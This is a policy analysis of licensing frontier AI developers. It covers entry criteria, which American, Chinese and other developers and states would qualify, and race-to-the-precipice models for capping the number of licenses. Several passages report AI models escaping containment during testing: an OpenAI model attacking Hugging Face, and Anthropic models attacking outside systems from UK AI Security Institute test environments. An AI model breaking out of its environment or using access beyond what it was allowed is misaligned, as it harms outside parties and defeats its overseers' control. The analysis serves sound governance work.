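Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies according to measures such as their total yearly spending on AI research. Accountants can check spending more easily than engineers can reconstruct a training run. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) counts development costs however a company treats them in its accounts, so a company could not avoid the test by reclassifying them. But a spending test could still miss a small group that copied expensive methods cheaply.

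Revenue is a worse measure, because a laboratory can do frontier research without a product to sell. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions Safe Superintelligence, a company worth about $32 billion whose website had about 320 words. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model.

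Anyone training a model above a certain scale should need a license, but having already trained one that large is a poor requirement for getting it, because newcomers could meet it only by breaking the law. An authority worried about companies hoarding licenses could instead ask applicants for proof of funding and access to chips.

### Risk management

Under this criterion, an applicant would have to show that it looks for dangers in its models and acts on what it finds. A written policy proves little, because most serious applicants would have one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies and describes shared elements, such as capability levels that call for new safeguards.

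*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave these policies a median score of 18%. A developer that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored only a little over 50%. Under a relative criterion, such as admitting the top half of applicants, an authority could license a developer that scored 18%. An absolute pass mark of 60% would have excluded everyone, including the hypothetical developer with the best practices. The absolute mark is still the better choice if it reflects what safety requires, and an authority that finds no qualified applicants should issue no licenses.

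These scores measure documents, so they favor companies that write well. Checking what a company does takes an auditor with access to its staff, systems and confidential records. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed auditors would assess the largest developers continuously (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have auditors confirm a developer's safeguards before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so a licensing authority should assign the auditor.

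### Protection of model weights

A security criterion measures how hard it would be for an outsider or a disloyal employee to copy the model's weights. The authority can test this directly by hiring people to attempt a theft. The standard should be absolute rather than relative to other developers, because even the most secure developer may be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service.

Developers that publish their weights could never pass a test of weight security. An authority that applied this criterion to release as well as training would in effect ban open-weight frontier models, and it should make that decision openly. A company that guards its weights well could also pass while letting its methods leak, and a rival that obtained those methods could train a similar model. Ball and Ramakrishnan list the handling of secret algorithms among the activities a regulator should watch.

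The authority would need to test separately whether a model can get out of its testing environment, because protection against thieves does not show that a developer can contain its own model.

### Incident record

Past incidents are evidence of how a developer behaves under pressure, but simply counting them is misleading. A company that tests its models hard and reports everything will appear worse than one that rarely checks for problems. A newcomer will have no incidents on its record because it hasn't developed anything yet.

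The FRONTIER Act would give regulators more information about incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt incidents during structured testing, so developers wouldn't have to report every failed experiment. But the Hugging Face attack began in a test and did damage outside it. An authority should therefore count any incident that affects outsiders, even if it began in a test.

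If reporting an incident always hurt a company's chances of a license, the company would have a strong reason to hide the next one. The licensing body would do better to refuse a license for concealment, or for failing to fix a known problem, and to count a prompt report in the applicant's favor. Inspectors and protected whistleblowers would still have to find what companies leave out.

### Financial cover for harm

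An applicant could show that it can pay for harm through insurance, a bond or its own assets. An authority can easily verify this from contracts and accounts, but deciding how much to require is harder. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could ask a judge to halt a model if it foresaw losses above $1 billion in the near term, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If applicants also had to have $1 billion in cover, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would need two years of revenue to pay for one such event.

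A rich, careless company would pass this test more easily than a careful university consortium. An insurer might correct for that by charging careless developers more, if it could identify them. A state could also guarantee the debts of its developers, which would help smaller applicants and give the state a reason to supervise them. No amount of cover would pay for a catastrophe, so this test can't replace the safety tests.

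### Fitness of owners and managers

Bank regulators commonly check who controls a bank before letting it open. The FRONTIER Act takes a step in this direction by creating a public register of large frontier developers and requiring them to tell the Commerce Department who ultimately owns them. These disclosures would help a licensing authority find hidden backers, including foreign governments.

Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal, AI companies would need a public charter and have to seek approval again every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Each company would have a safety specialist on its board and an independent chief safety officer. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would let the government bar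 some offenders from the industry for ten years, which would stop an executive who lost one license from applying for another under a new company name.

Fitness is the easiest criterion to abuse. A government could call a critic unfit, and the United States and China could each reject the other's executives as security risks. An international authority should limit the grounds to things it can prove, such as a fraud conviction or a false statement to an inspector. Some reckless people with clean records would pass this test, so the authority would have to use the other criteria to exclude them.

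### A sponsoring state in good standing

An applicant would have to show that the state responsible for the developer has adequate laws and enforces them. An international body could verify both, as in the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose. A state's good standing should depend only on whether it meets its AI duties, or governments will use licenses as leverage in unrelated disputes.

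A careful company could lose its license because its government failed an inspection. But if companies could switch sponsors at will, they would look for the most lenient state. It would be fairer to give the sponsoring state a fixed period to correct its failings, with closer international inspection of the company in the meantime. After the events of June 2026, other states might also want a sponsor to promise to restrict models only under published rules.

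### Matching safeguards to the hazard

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US policy document from November, suggests a way to set the level of these requirements. Standards officials, the national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a scale of AI hazards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards required at each level. It is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

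Under the framework, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced AI, with full access to their models and facilities, and would review safeguards while a model was in training. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would be independently tested before deployment, and contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties. The framework does not set out a licensing system, but a licensing authority could use the scale as an absolute test by requiring each applicant to have the safeguards for its model's hazard level.

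Assigning the hazard level is the hard part. Ball and Ramakrishnan think experts still disagree too much about dangerous properties, and how to measure them, for a law to use those properties as its trigger. They also note that such properties are hardest to detect during training, when they are most likely to appear. Completing the scale in six months therefore looks optimistic. An authority could start with a compute or spending threshold to decide who must apply, assign a provisional hazard level based on the developer's plans, and have examiners raise the level if the model proves more dangerous than expected. A developer without the safeguards for the higher level would have to stop training until it had them.

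## Which current developers and states would qualify

Going by public evidence from 2026, five developers, all American, would meet a lenient set of entry criteria. Three of them would probably meet a moderate set if the United States agreed to sponsor them. No developer has shown that it meets a strict set.

The lenient set of criteria requires scale and a published safety framework, which explains how the developer will look for dangers and respond to them. The moderate set adds testing by outsiders and a sponsoring state willing to join the licensing system. The strict set also requires strong protection of model weights and a year without a serious containment failure, meaning that a developer's model gets into other people's computer systems during testing or internal use.

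The obvious candidates are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Xiaomi in China.

### Scale

At least ten of the twelve have either a model close to the frontier or the money and chips to train one. Google and Meta are among five companies that held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The collection also lists Colossus 2, the Tennessee site of xAI's parent company SpaceX, as the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute used by five top developers, including OpenAI. Anthropic was using the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article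 in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

The same article reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The US government returned the applications without acting on them, but companies that can order on that scale clearly have the funds. The smaller Chinese developers pass because their models are strong. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked sixth in the world in September on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) uses GLM 5.3, made by Zhipu (also called Z.ai), to represent China in a comparison with Anthropic's best model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked high on public leaderboards this year, according to Heffernan (2026)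 in *United States vs China*, a survey on a financial news site. The scale of Mistral and Xiaomi is unknown.

A fixed compute threshold would not keep Chinese developers out. The United States now requires an export license for chips going to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s, which the US government considers a very small cluster. At full speed, a cluster of that size performs about 7.6 × 10^17 operations per second, so it would reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in 1.3 × 10^7 seconds, or five months.

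### Safety frameworks and independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest independent check on developers' safety practices. The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the summer edition in July. It collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, sent them a survey, and asked seven experts to grade them in six areas using 37 indicators. One of the experts was Robert Trager, who was lead author on the plan for an international body that certifies states.

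Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, Zhipu and Alibaba a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The index left out Moonshot, ByteDance and Xiaomi. The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very capable AI. The best grade in that area was a D+.

These grades would be a fragile entry criterion. Google DeepMind's average was 2.01 on a scale where a C is worth 2.0. If each of the seven experts counts equally and one had graded it a single step lower throughout, such as C- instead of C, its average would have fallen by 0.3 ÷ 7, or about 0.04, to below a C. The experts also had less information about Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, which publishes open-weight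 models, told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its way of developing AI.

A simpler test is whether a developer has published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not, and the Future of Life Institute advises Mistral to publish a full framework and governance structure. It is unknown whether Moonshot, ByteDance or Xiaomi has published one. The lenient set therefore admits five American companies, including xAI, which failed the index overall and for which the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

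The test is also easy to pass, and developers can weaken their commitments afterward. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have established a durable alternative. If a license depends on a framework, the license holder should need the authority's consent to change that framework.

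Chinese developers fail this test because they lack a written company framework, which any of them could produce within weeks. American companies publish more, partly because their government requires less of them. The institute thinks the ratings of Zhipu and Alibaba largely reflect China's regulatory environment, and it criticizes Zhipu for deferring entirely to government guidance. A licensing authority could instead certify Chinese regulation as equivalent to a company framework, so that developers who follow it would meet the criterion.

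### Outside testing and the combined results

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a usable definition of outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The code exempts them if the model is already proven comparably safe or if they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. An authority that adopted this definition should drop the second exemption, since it could supply the evaluator itself.

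OpenAI passes because the institute singled out its external testing as strong. Anthropic passes because the UK AI Security Institute runs its models in government test environments. Google probably passes, since it received the same C+ for risk assessment as the other two, and half the indicators in that area concern outside scrutiny. Meta received a D+ in that area and xAI a D-, so it is unclear whether either passes. The three Chinese companies in the index and Mistral all received an F. The American and British governments jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3, but it is unknown whether Moonshot helped or whether the assessment took place before the model's release.

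All dates in the table are from 2026. The last column assumes that the developer's home state joins.

| Developer | Overall grade: Future of Life Institute, July | Scale | Published framework: Future of Life Institute, June | Outside testing | Strong weight security | Year without a serious containment failure | Highest set met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C | Yes: Epoch AI, September | Yes | Yes: Future of Life Institute, June | Unknown | No: OpenAI's disclosure, July | Moderate |
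| Anthropic | C+ | Yes: ChinaTalk, November | Yes | Yes: Leicht, 2026 | Unknown | No: Leicht, 2026 | Moderate |
| Google | C | Yes: Epoch AI, April | Yes | Probably: Future of Life Institute, June | Unknown | Unknown | Probably moderate |
| Meta | D+ | Yes: Epoch AI, April | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Lenient |
| xAI | F | Yes: Epoch AI, November | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Lenient |
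| Zhipu | D- | Yes: Ahmed, November | No | Unknown | No, open weights: NDTV, July | Unknown | None |
| Alibaba | D- | Yes: ChinaTalk, November | No | Unknown | No, open weights: NDTV, July | Unknown | None |
| DeepSeek | F | Yes: The Business Times, October | No | Unknown | No, open weights: NDTV, July | Unknown | None |
| Mistral | F | Unknown | No | Unknown | No, open weights: NDTV, July | Unknown | None |
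| Moonshot | Not rated | Yes: Heffernan, October | Unknown | Unknown | No, open weights: Heffernan, October | Unknown | Unknown |
| ByteDance | Not rated | Yes: ChinaTalk, November | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Xiaomi | Not rated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

If the authority had six licenses and used the moderate criteria, three to five developers would qualify, depending on whether Meta and xAI met the criteria. All of them would be American, and at least one license would go unused. If China joined and the five Chinese developers that pass on scale also published frameworks and accepted outside testing, as many as ten developers could qualify, and the authority might have to turn away four.

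Unless Trump drops his opposition to binding AI regulation, no American developer has a willing sponsor and no one meets the moderate set of criteria.

### Containment failures and the strict criteria

Two of the twelve developers have a documented failure. OpenAI's is the July attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's is the set of attacks Leicht describes, which came from inside the UK AI Security Institute's test environments. It is unknown whether models from the other ten, including Google and Meta, got into outside systems in the past year, so the lack of a documented failure doesn't show that those developers have a clean record.

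The Anthropic case raises the question of who is responsible for a breach, because a government body built and ran the environment that failed to contain the model. If the authority counts such a failure against the developer, companies will hesitate to give their most dangerous models to outside testers, even though the moderate set requires it. It would be fairer to hold whoever ran the environment responsible for the breach and to treat the model's behavior as evidence of how hazardous it is.

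Read literally, the strict set would bar OpenAI until July 2027 and Anthropic for a year after its latest failure, even though these two developers have the highest safety grades from the Future of Life Institute. This is probably partly because they also test and publish more. The four companies that ignored the institute's survey have no documented failure in the table. The institute finished collecting evidence before the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's grade may fall in the next index.

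A clean-record rule favors developers that run fewer tests. Suppose that each demanding test of a model has a 1% chance of ending in an escape. A developer that runs 200 such tests in a year has an 87% chance of at least one escape (1 − 0.99^200), while a developer that runs ten has a chance of about 10%, though it is no safer. The 1% is invented, but at any constant rate, the developer that runs more tests is more likely to record a failure.

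The strict set therefore penalizes developers that disclose failures. If the authority instead refused licenses only for failures that developers concealed or didn't fix, OpenAI and Anthropic could still qualify.

Weight security is harder to assess because there is almost no public evidence, and the index has no separate indicator for it. Mistral and at least four of the Chinese companies fail this requirement while they publish their weights. The large American developers do not publish the weights of their leading models, but no independent body has published a test showing that any of them could stop a state-backed thief. Since the applicant has to prove its case, no leading developer qualifies under the strict set, even with a fairer rule on incidents.

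Protecting weights also would not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that America's advantage in training compute alone would give it a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation. China's embassy called accusations of distillation against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

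### The gap between American and Chinese models

The gap between American and Chinese models matters because an authority might license only developers close to the leader. Researchers usually measure it by how long ago the best American model scored as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

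The latest figure is similar. On November 27, Ahmed reported an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and warned that the gap could grow to nine months. 80,000 Hours' podcast transcript *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

Other measures make the gap look negligible. The Business Times article cites a calculation by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that top Chinese models were 3% behind on LiveBench in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% on Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. In March, the leading American model had 1,503 points there and the leading Chinese model had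 1,464.

Such percentages are a poor measure of capability. Arena's points work like chess ratings, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A lead of 39 points implies that voters prefer the American model 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 56% of the time. Adding a thousand points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap without changing that prediction. LiveBench scores are capped at 100, so models near the top can differ by only a few points. The lag in months is a better guide for licensing because it indicates how soon a capability that worries regulators in one country will appear in the other.

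Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many leading open models are Chinese, but this figure compares open and closed models, so it should not replace the estimate of six to seven months for the national gap.

A license that required a developer to be within six months of the leader would exclude every Chinese developer, based on the November figures. A nine-month limit would admit the best of them, though barely if Ahmed's warning comes true. A 14-month limit would have admitted at least one Chinese developer at all times since 2023, and a three-month limit would have admitted none. If the threshold were based on scores, the outcome could depend on the choice of test. DeepSeek's LiveBench score was 97% of Anthropic's, so DeepSeek would pass a 95% rule. The Chinese side would fail that rule on the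 index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Ahmed gives it 47, or 72% of the American side's 65.

The United States can also influence the gap. On November 16, its Commerce Department restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. ChinaTalk estimates that by the end of 2028, the rule will delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month for every ten percentage points of this rented compute it stops. It cautions that the effect on models would probably be smaller, because of distillation and possible theft. Still, under a relative threshold, one member of the licensing system could use export controls to push another member's developers below it, so China would have little reason to sign an agreement containing such a threshold.

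Washington would also find it hard to say how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian), a researcher on Chinese AI at the institute GovAI describes asking people in the capital this question. None had a clear answer, and she infers from American policy that the implicit one is "the larger, the better." An absolute capability threshold would avoid both problems.

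### National shares of compute

An October estimate from Epoch AI finds that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. The ratio of American to Chinese compute is thus about 7 to 1. 80,000 Hours puts it at 16 to 1. Heffernan attributes the same ratio to the Institute for Progress, but as an advantage in training compute, which is a narrower measure than where chips are located.

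Estimates of China's compute also depend on whether they include chips that its companies rent abroad or smuggle in. In the spring, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* included both and estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same total peak speed). Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), put the world total at 17.1 million. These figures would give China about 16% of the total, although they may not refer to the same date. ChinaTalk warns that its estimate is reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

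China's own chip production would not support its frontier AI industry at its present size. Epoch expects Huawei, the country's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Smuggled chips made up perhaps a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. By November 2026, rented chips made up about a fifth of China's total compute and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models.

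A Chinese developer's largest training runs may take place in Malaysia. Epoch tracks overseas compute at sites with links to Chinese tenants, and roughly 94% of it is at three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor. If home states license developers and host states license data centers, Malaysia would have more to supervise than most countries with their own AI company.

### The United States and China as sponsoring states

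The United States has the developers and most of the compute, and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models proved that it has power over its companies. It lacks a published standard and a well-staffed civilian agency to apply one, so another government asked to certify it as a sponsor would find few rules to assess.

China has at least five developers of sufficient scale. It also has strong regulators, and the Future of Life Institute gives them much of the credit for what Chinese companies do on safety. But outsiders would find it hard to verify how China supervises its developers, which weakens it as a sponsor. China also depends on foreign suppliers. Epoch estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks, so other states could put more pressure on it if it broke an agreement.

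Any licensing system must include the two countries, whatever a certifier thinks of their regulators, because excluding either would leave a large part of frontier development unlicensed.

### Eight other states

None of the other states commonly called AI powers has a developer that meets even the lenient set. Several could still be competent sponsors or hosts, and a few control something that frontier developers need.

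| State | Developers | Compute | Role in the chip supply | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral | Marginal: Epoch AI, May 2025 | Minor | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, under an American parent | Unknown | Chip designs from Arm | AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot license them |
| Canada | Cohere | Unknown | Minor | AI safety institute; a general AI bill lapsed in January 2025 |
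| Japan | None at the frontier | Marginal: Epoch AI, May 2025 | Chipmaking machines and materials | AI safety institute; a 2025 law without penalties |
| South Korea | None at the frontier | Unknown | Memory chips from Samsung and SK Hynix | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| India | None at the frontier | Unknown | Minor in manufacturing | AI safety institute; guidelines in place of a statute |
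| United Arab Emirates | Falcon models, from a state-backed institute | Unknown; agreed a five-gigawatt site with the US in May 2025 | Buyer | No frontier regulator |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, owned by the state's investment fund | Unknown | Buyer | A data and AI authority that also promotes the industry |

France comes closest to having an applicant of its own, Mistral, and is backed by the strongest regulator, the European Commission. But Mistral came last in the safety index, and the strict set of criteria would exclude it because it publishes its models' weights. It could probably meet the lenient set by writing a proper framework, if it has the scale.

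Britain has expertise in testing but no frontier company under its control. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could claim a share in supervising it, but the United States would probably insist on sponsoring Google as a whole. The UK AI Security Institute might be more useful as a tester for the international authority, though it would first have to explain how models attacked outside systems from its test environments.

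South Korea and Japan have more influence over frontier AI than one would expect from their models. South Korean companies lead the world in memory chips, and Epoch thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 without access to foreign memory chips. South Korea's new AI law also makes it one of the few countries outside the EU with binding duties for developers. Taiwan has an even stronger position because its company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes. But few governments recognize Taiwan as a state, which would complicate its role in a treaty.

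Canada and India have researchers and engineers, but there is little public evidence that either has frontier-scale compute. India also has the world's largest population, which gives it a strong claim to a voice in the system but doesn't help an Indian company pass a safety test.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and land for data centers, but they need American permission to import the best chips. In both countries, the government owns or backs the leading developer. A licensing authority would therefore have to ask whether an Emirati or Saudi regulator could refuse or punish a company in which its own government has a stake.

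Countries outside the United States, China and Europe may quickly gain a larger share of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 the United States will have 69%, China 15%, Europe 5% and all other countries 11%. The paper projects that these other countries will overtake Europe because a few very large projects there already add up to almost 24 gigawatts, compared with a projected 21 for all of Europe. Some of those projects may never open, but if most do, several states that now have no frontier developer could be hosting one by the time a licensing treaty takes effect.

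## How many licenses to issue

A licensing authority that sets a cap has to weigh the risk of accidents against the risk of concentrating power. Each extra developer adds another chance of a serious accident and puts more pressure on its rivals to cut corners. With very few developers, each one holds more power, fewer competent outsiders can check its work, and an error in one model affects a larger share of the people who use AI. Arithmetic and economic models help estimate the accident risk, but concentrated power is much harder to measure, so the case for issuing more licenses rests mainly on qualitative argument.

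### What each extra developer adds to the accident risk

Suppose each licensed developer has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophic accident, and accidents at different developers are independent. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then about 2% with two developers, 4.9% with five and 9.6% with ten. Over ten years, it is about 18% with two developers and 45% with six. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure. For N developers that each have a yearly risk p, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

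Accidents at different developers are probably not independent, since the developers use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. Suppose each developer has a 1% yearly risk of an accident, and half of that risk comes from a cause that would affect all of them, such as a flaw in a shared safety technique. Ten developers would then have a combined yearly risk of 5.4%, compared with 9.6% if their accidents were independent. If all the risk came from a common cause, the total would stay at 1% however many licenses the authority issued. But a common-cause accident would hit every developer at once, so none could help with the recovery.

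The risk per developer may also depend on how many rivals it has. The last column of the table assumes that p starts at 1% for a lone developer and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each competitor.

| Licensed developers | Independent risks | Half of the risk shared | All of the risk shared | Risk rises with each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 8.7% |
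| 6 | 5.9% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 24.7% |

The value of p could also fall as N rises. If the danger comes from training runs, and the world's chips allow only a certain number of large runs a year, spreading those runs over more developers leaves the total risk about the same. In that case, a cap on developers would achieve little, and the authority should limit the runs instead.

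The formula treats all developers as equally careful. If an authority licensed the safest applicants first, each further license would go to a less careful developer, so the tenth would add more risk than the second. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AI development may suffer from the "unilateralist's curse," in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. If each of six developers had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous training run to be safe, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 47%, compared with 19% for two developers.

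### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models why p might depend on N. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

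A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher µ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team can get ahead by skimping on safety.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams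 choose 0.2, so the risk rises from 50% to 80%.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams can be careful. The risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) as long as µ is below en − e + 1. Above that level, it is (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n). If all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, so a close race is dangerous. The table gives the results for two races, one in which skimping matters a lot and enmity is at its maximum, and one in which skill matters more and enmity is moderate.

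| What the teams know | µ = 1, e = 1: two teams | µ = 1, e = 1: five teams | µ = 4, e = 0.5: two teams | µ = 4, e = 0.5: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, with two exceptions. When nobody knows any team's capability, the risk stays at zero until the number of teams exceeds µ/e, which is eight in the skill-dominated race. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, extra teams reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that skimp on safety. With e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two when µ is above about 3.8.

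Frontier developers know a lot about each other's AI systems from public tests, so the bottom row probably describes them best. In that row, extra teams always add risk. The model includes only the winner's chance of causing a disaster. If the losing teams can cause accidents too, having more developers adds further risk beyond the risk from racing.

However, Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its own safety level, which a licensing authority would not do. If the authority could hold every developer to a safety level of at least 0.95, the risk in this model could not exceed 5%, whether there were two teams or ten. A cap on licenses is therefore most useful if the authority can't fully enforce its safety standards.

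### What later models add

Safety also takes resources that developers could use for speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide limited resources between the two. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed and the risk rises. Past a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and still be exposed to a disaster caused by another firm.

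In the same model, the common proposal to restrict developers' computing power does not always reduce risk. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. When there are few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The researchers also found that a cautious government-backed project could make the private firms more careful, so such a project might deserve a license even though it would add to the number of developers.

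*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Each lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

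The number of labs, N, appears in this formula twice. Each lab considers only 1/N of the danger it creates, and it has N − 1 rivals it could win the prize from. With Gan's figures, the required reduction is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four, so labs become less willing to wait as their number grows. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. It levels off because four labs already put 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. A sixth lab would make no difference in this version, which holds the industry's total hazard fixed at a given speed. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, the risk keeps rising up to five labs, the most that Gan tested.

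Gan's results suggest that how fast licensed developers may go matters more than how many there are. Three labs under a common rule on research would have a 6% risk of catastrophe. If the rule could delay AI by at most a year, the risk would be 47%, still lower than for two labs racing freely. If only one of the three labs slowed to the rule's pace, the risk would be 57%. The comparison between the policies is more believable than any single percentage, because the percentages depend on a scenario Gan borrowed from the AI Futures Project, in which a full-speed race has a 75% chance of catastrophe. With a starting figure of 25%, the common rule reduces the risk to about 4%.

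Firms can also stop racing without a regulator if each learns soon enough that the other has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop for good. The danger depends only on how far the leader has gone, so a rival close behind adds none. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the disaster rate equals the percentage gain in profit from going further. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. A footnote extends the argument to more than two firms. But if each firm takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, or strongly suspects that the other never will, both may race until disaster is certain.

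In their main example, profits depend on a firm's technological lead, and γ measures how strongly. With two equal firms, rivalry adds γ/2 to the incentive to continue. Extending the formula to n equal firms gives γ(1 − 1/n), which is half of γ for two firms, five-sixths for six and nine-tenths for ten. The first few rivals therefore account for most of the pressure, much as in Gan's model. But monitoring gets harder as developers are added, because the number of pairs that must watch each other rises from one with two developers to 15 with six. A shared inspector would replace those 15 relationships with six.

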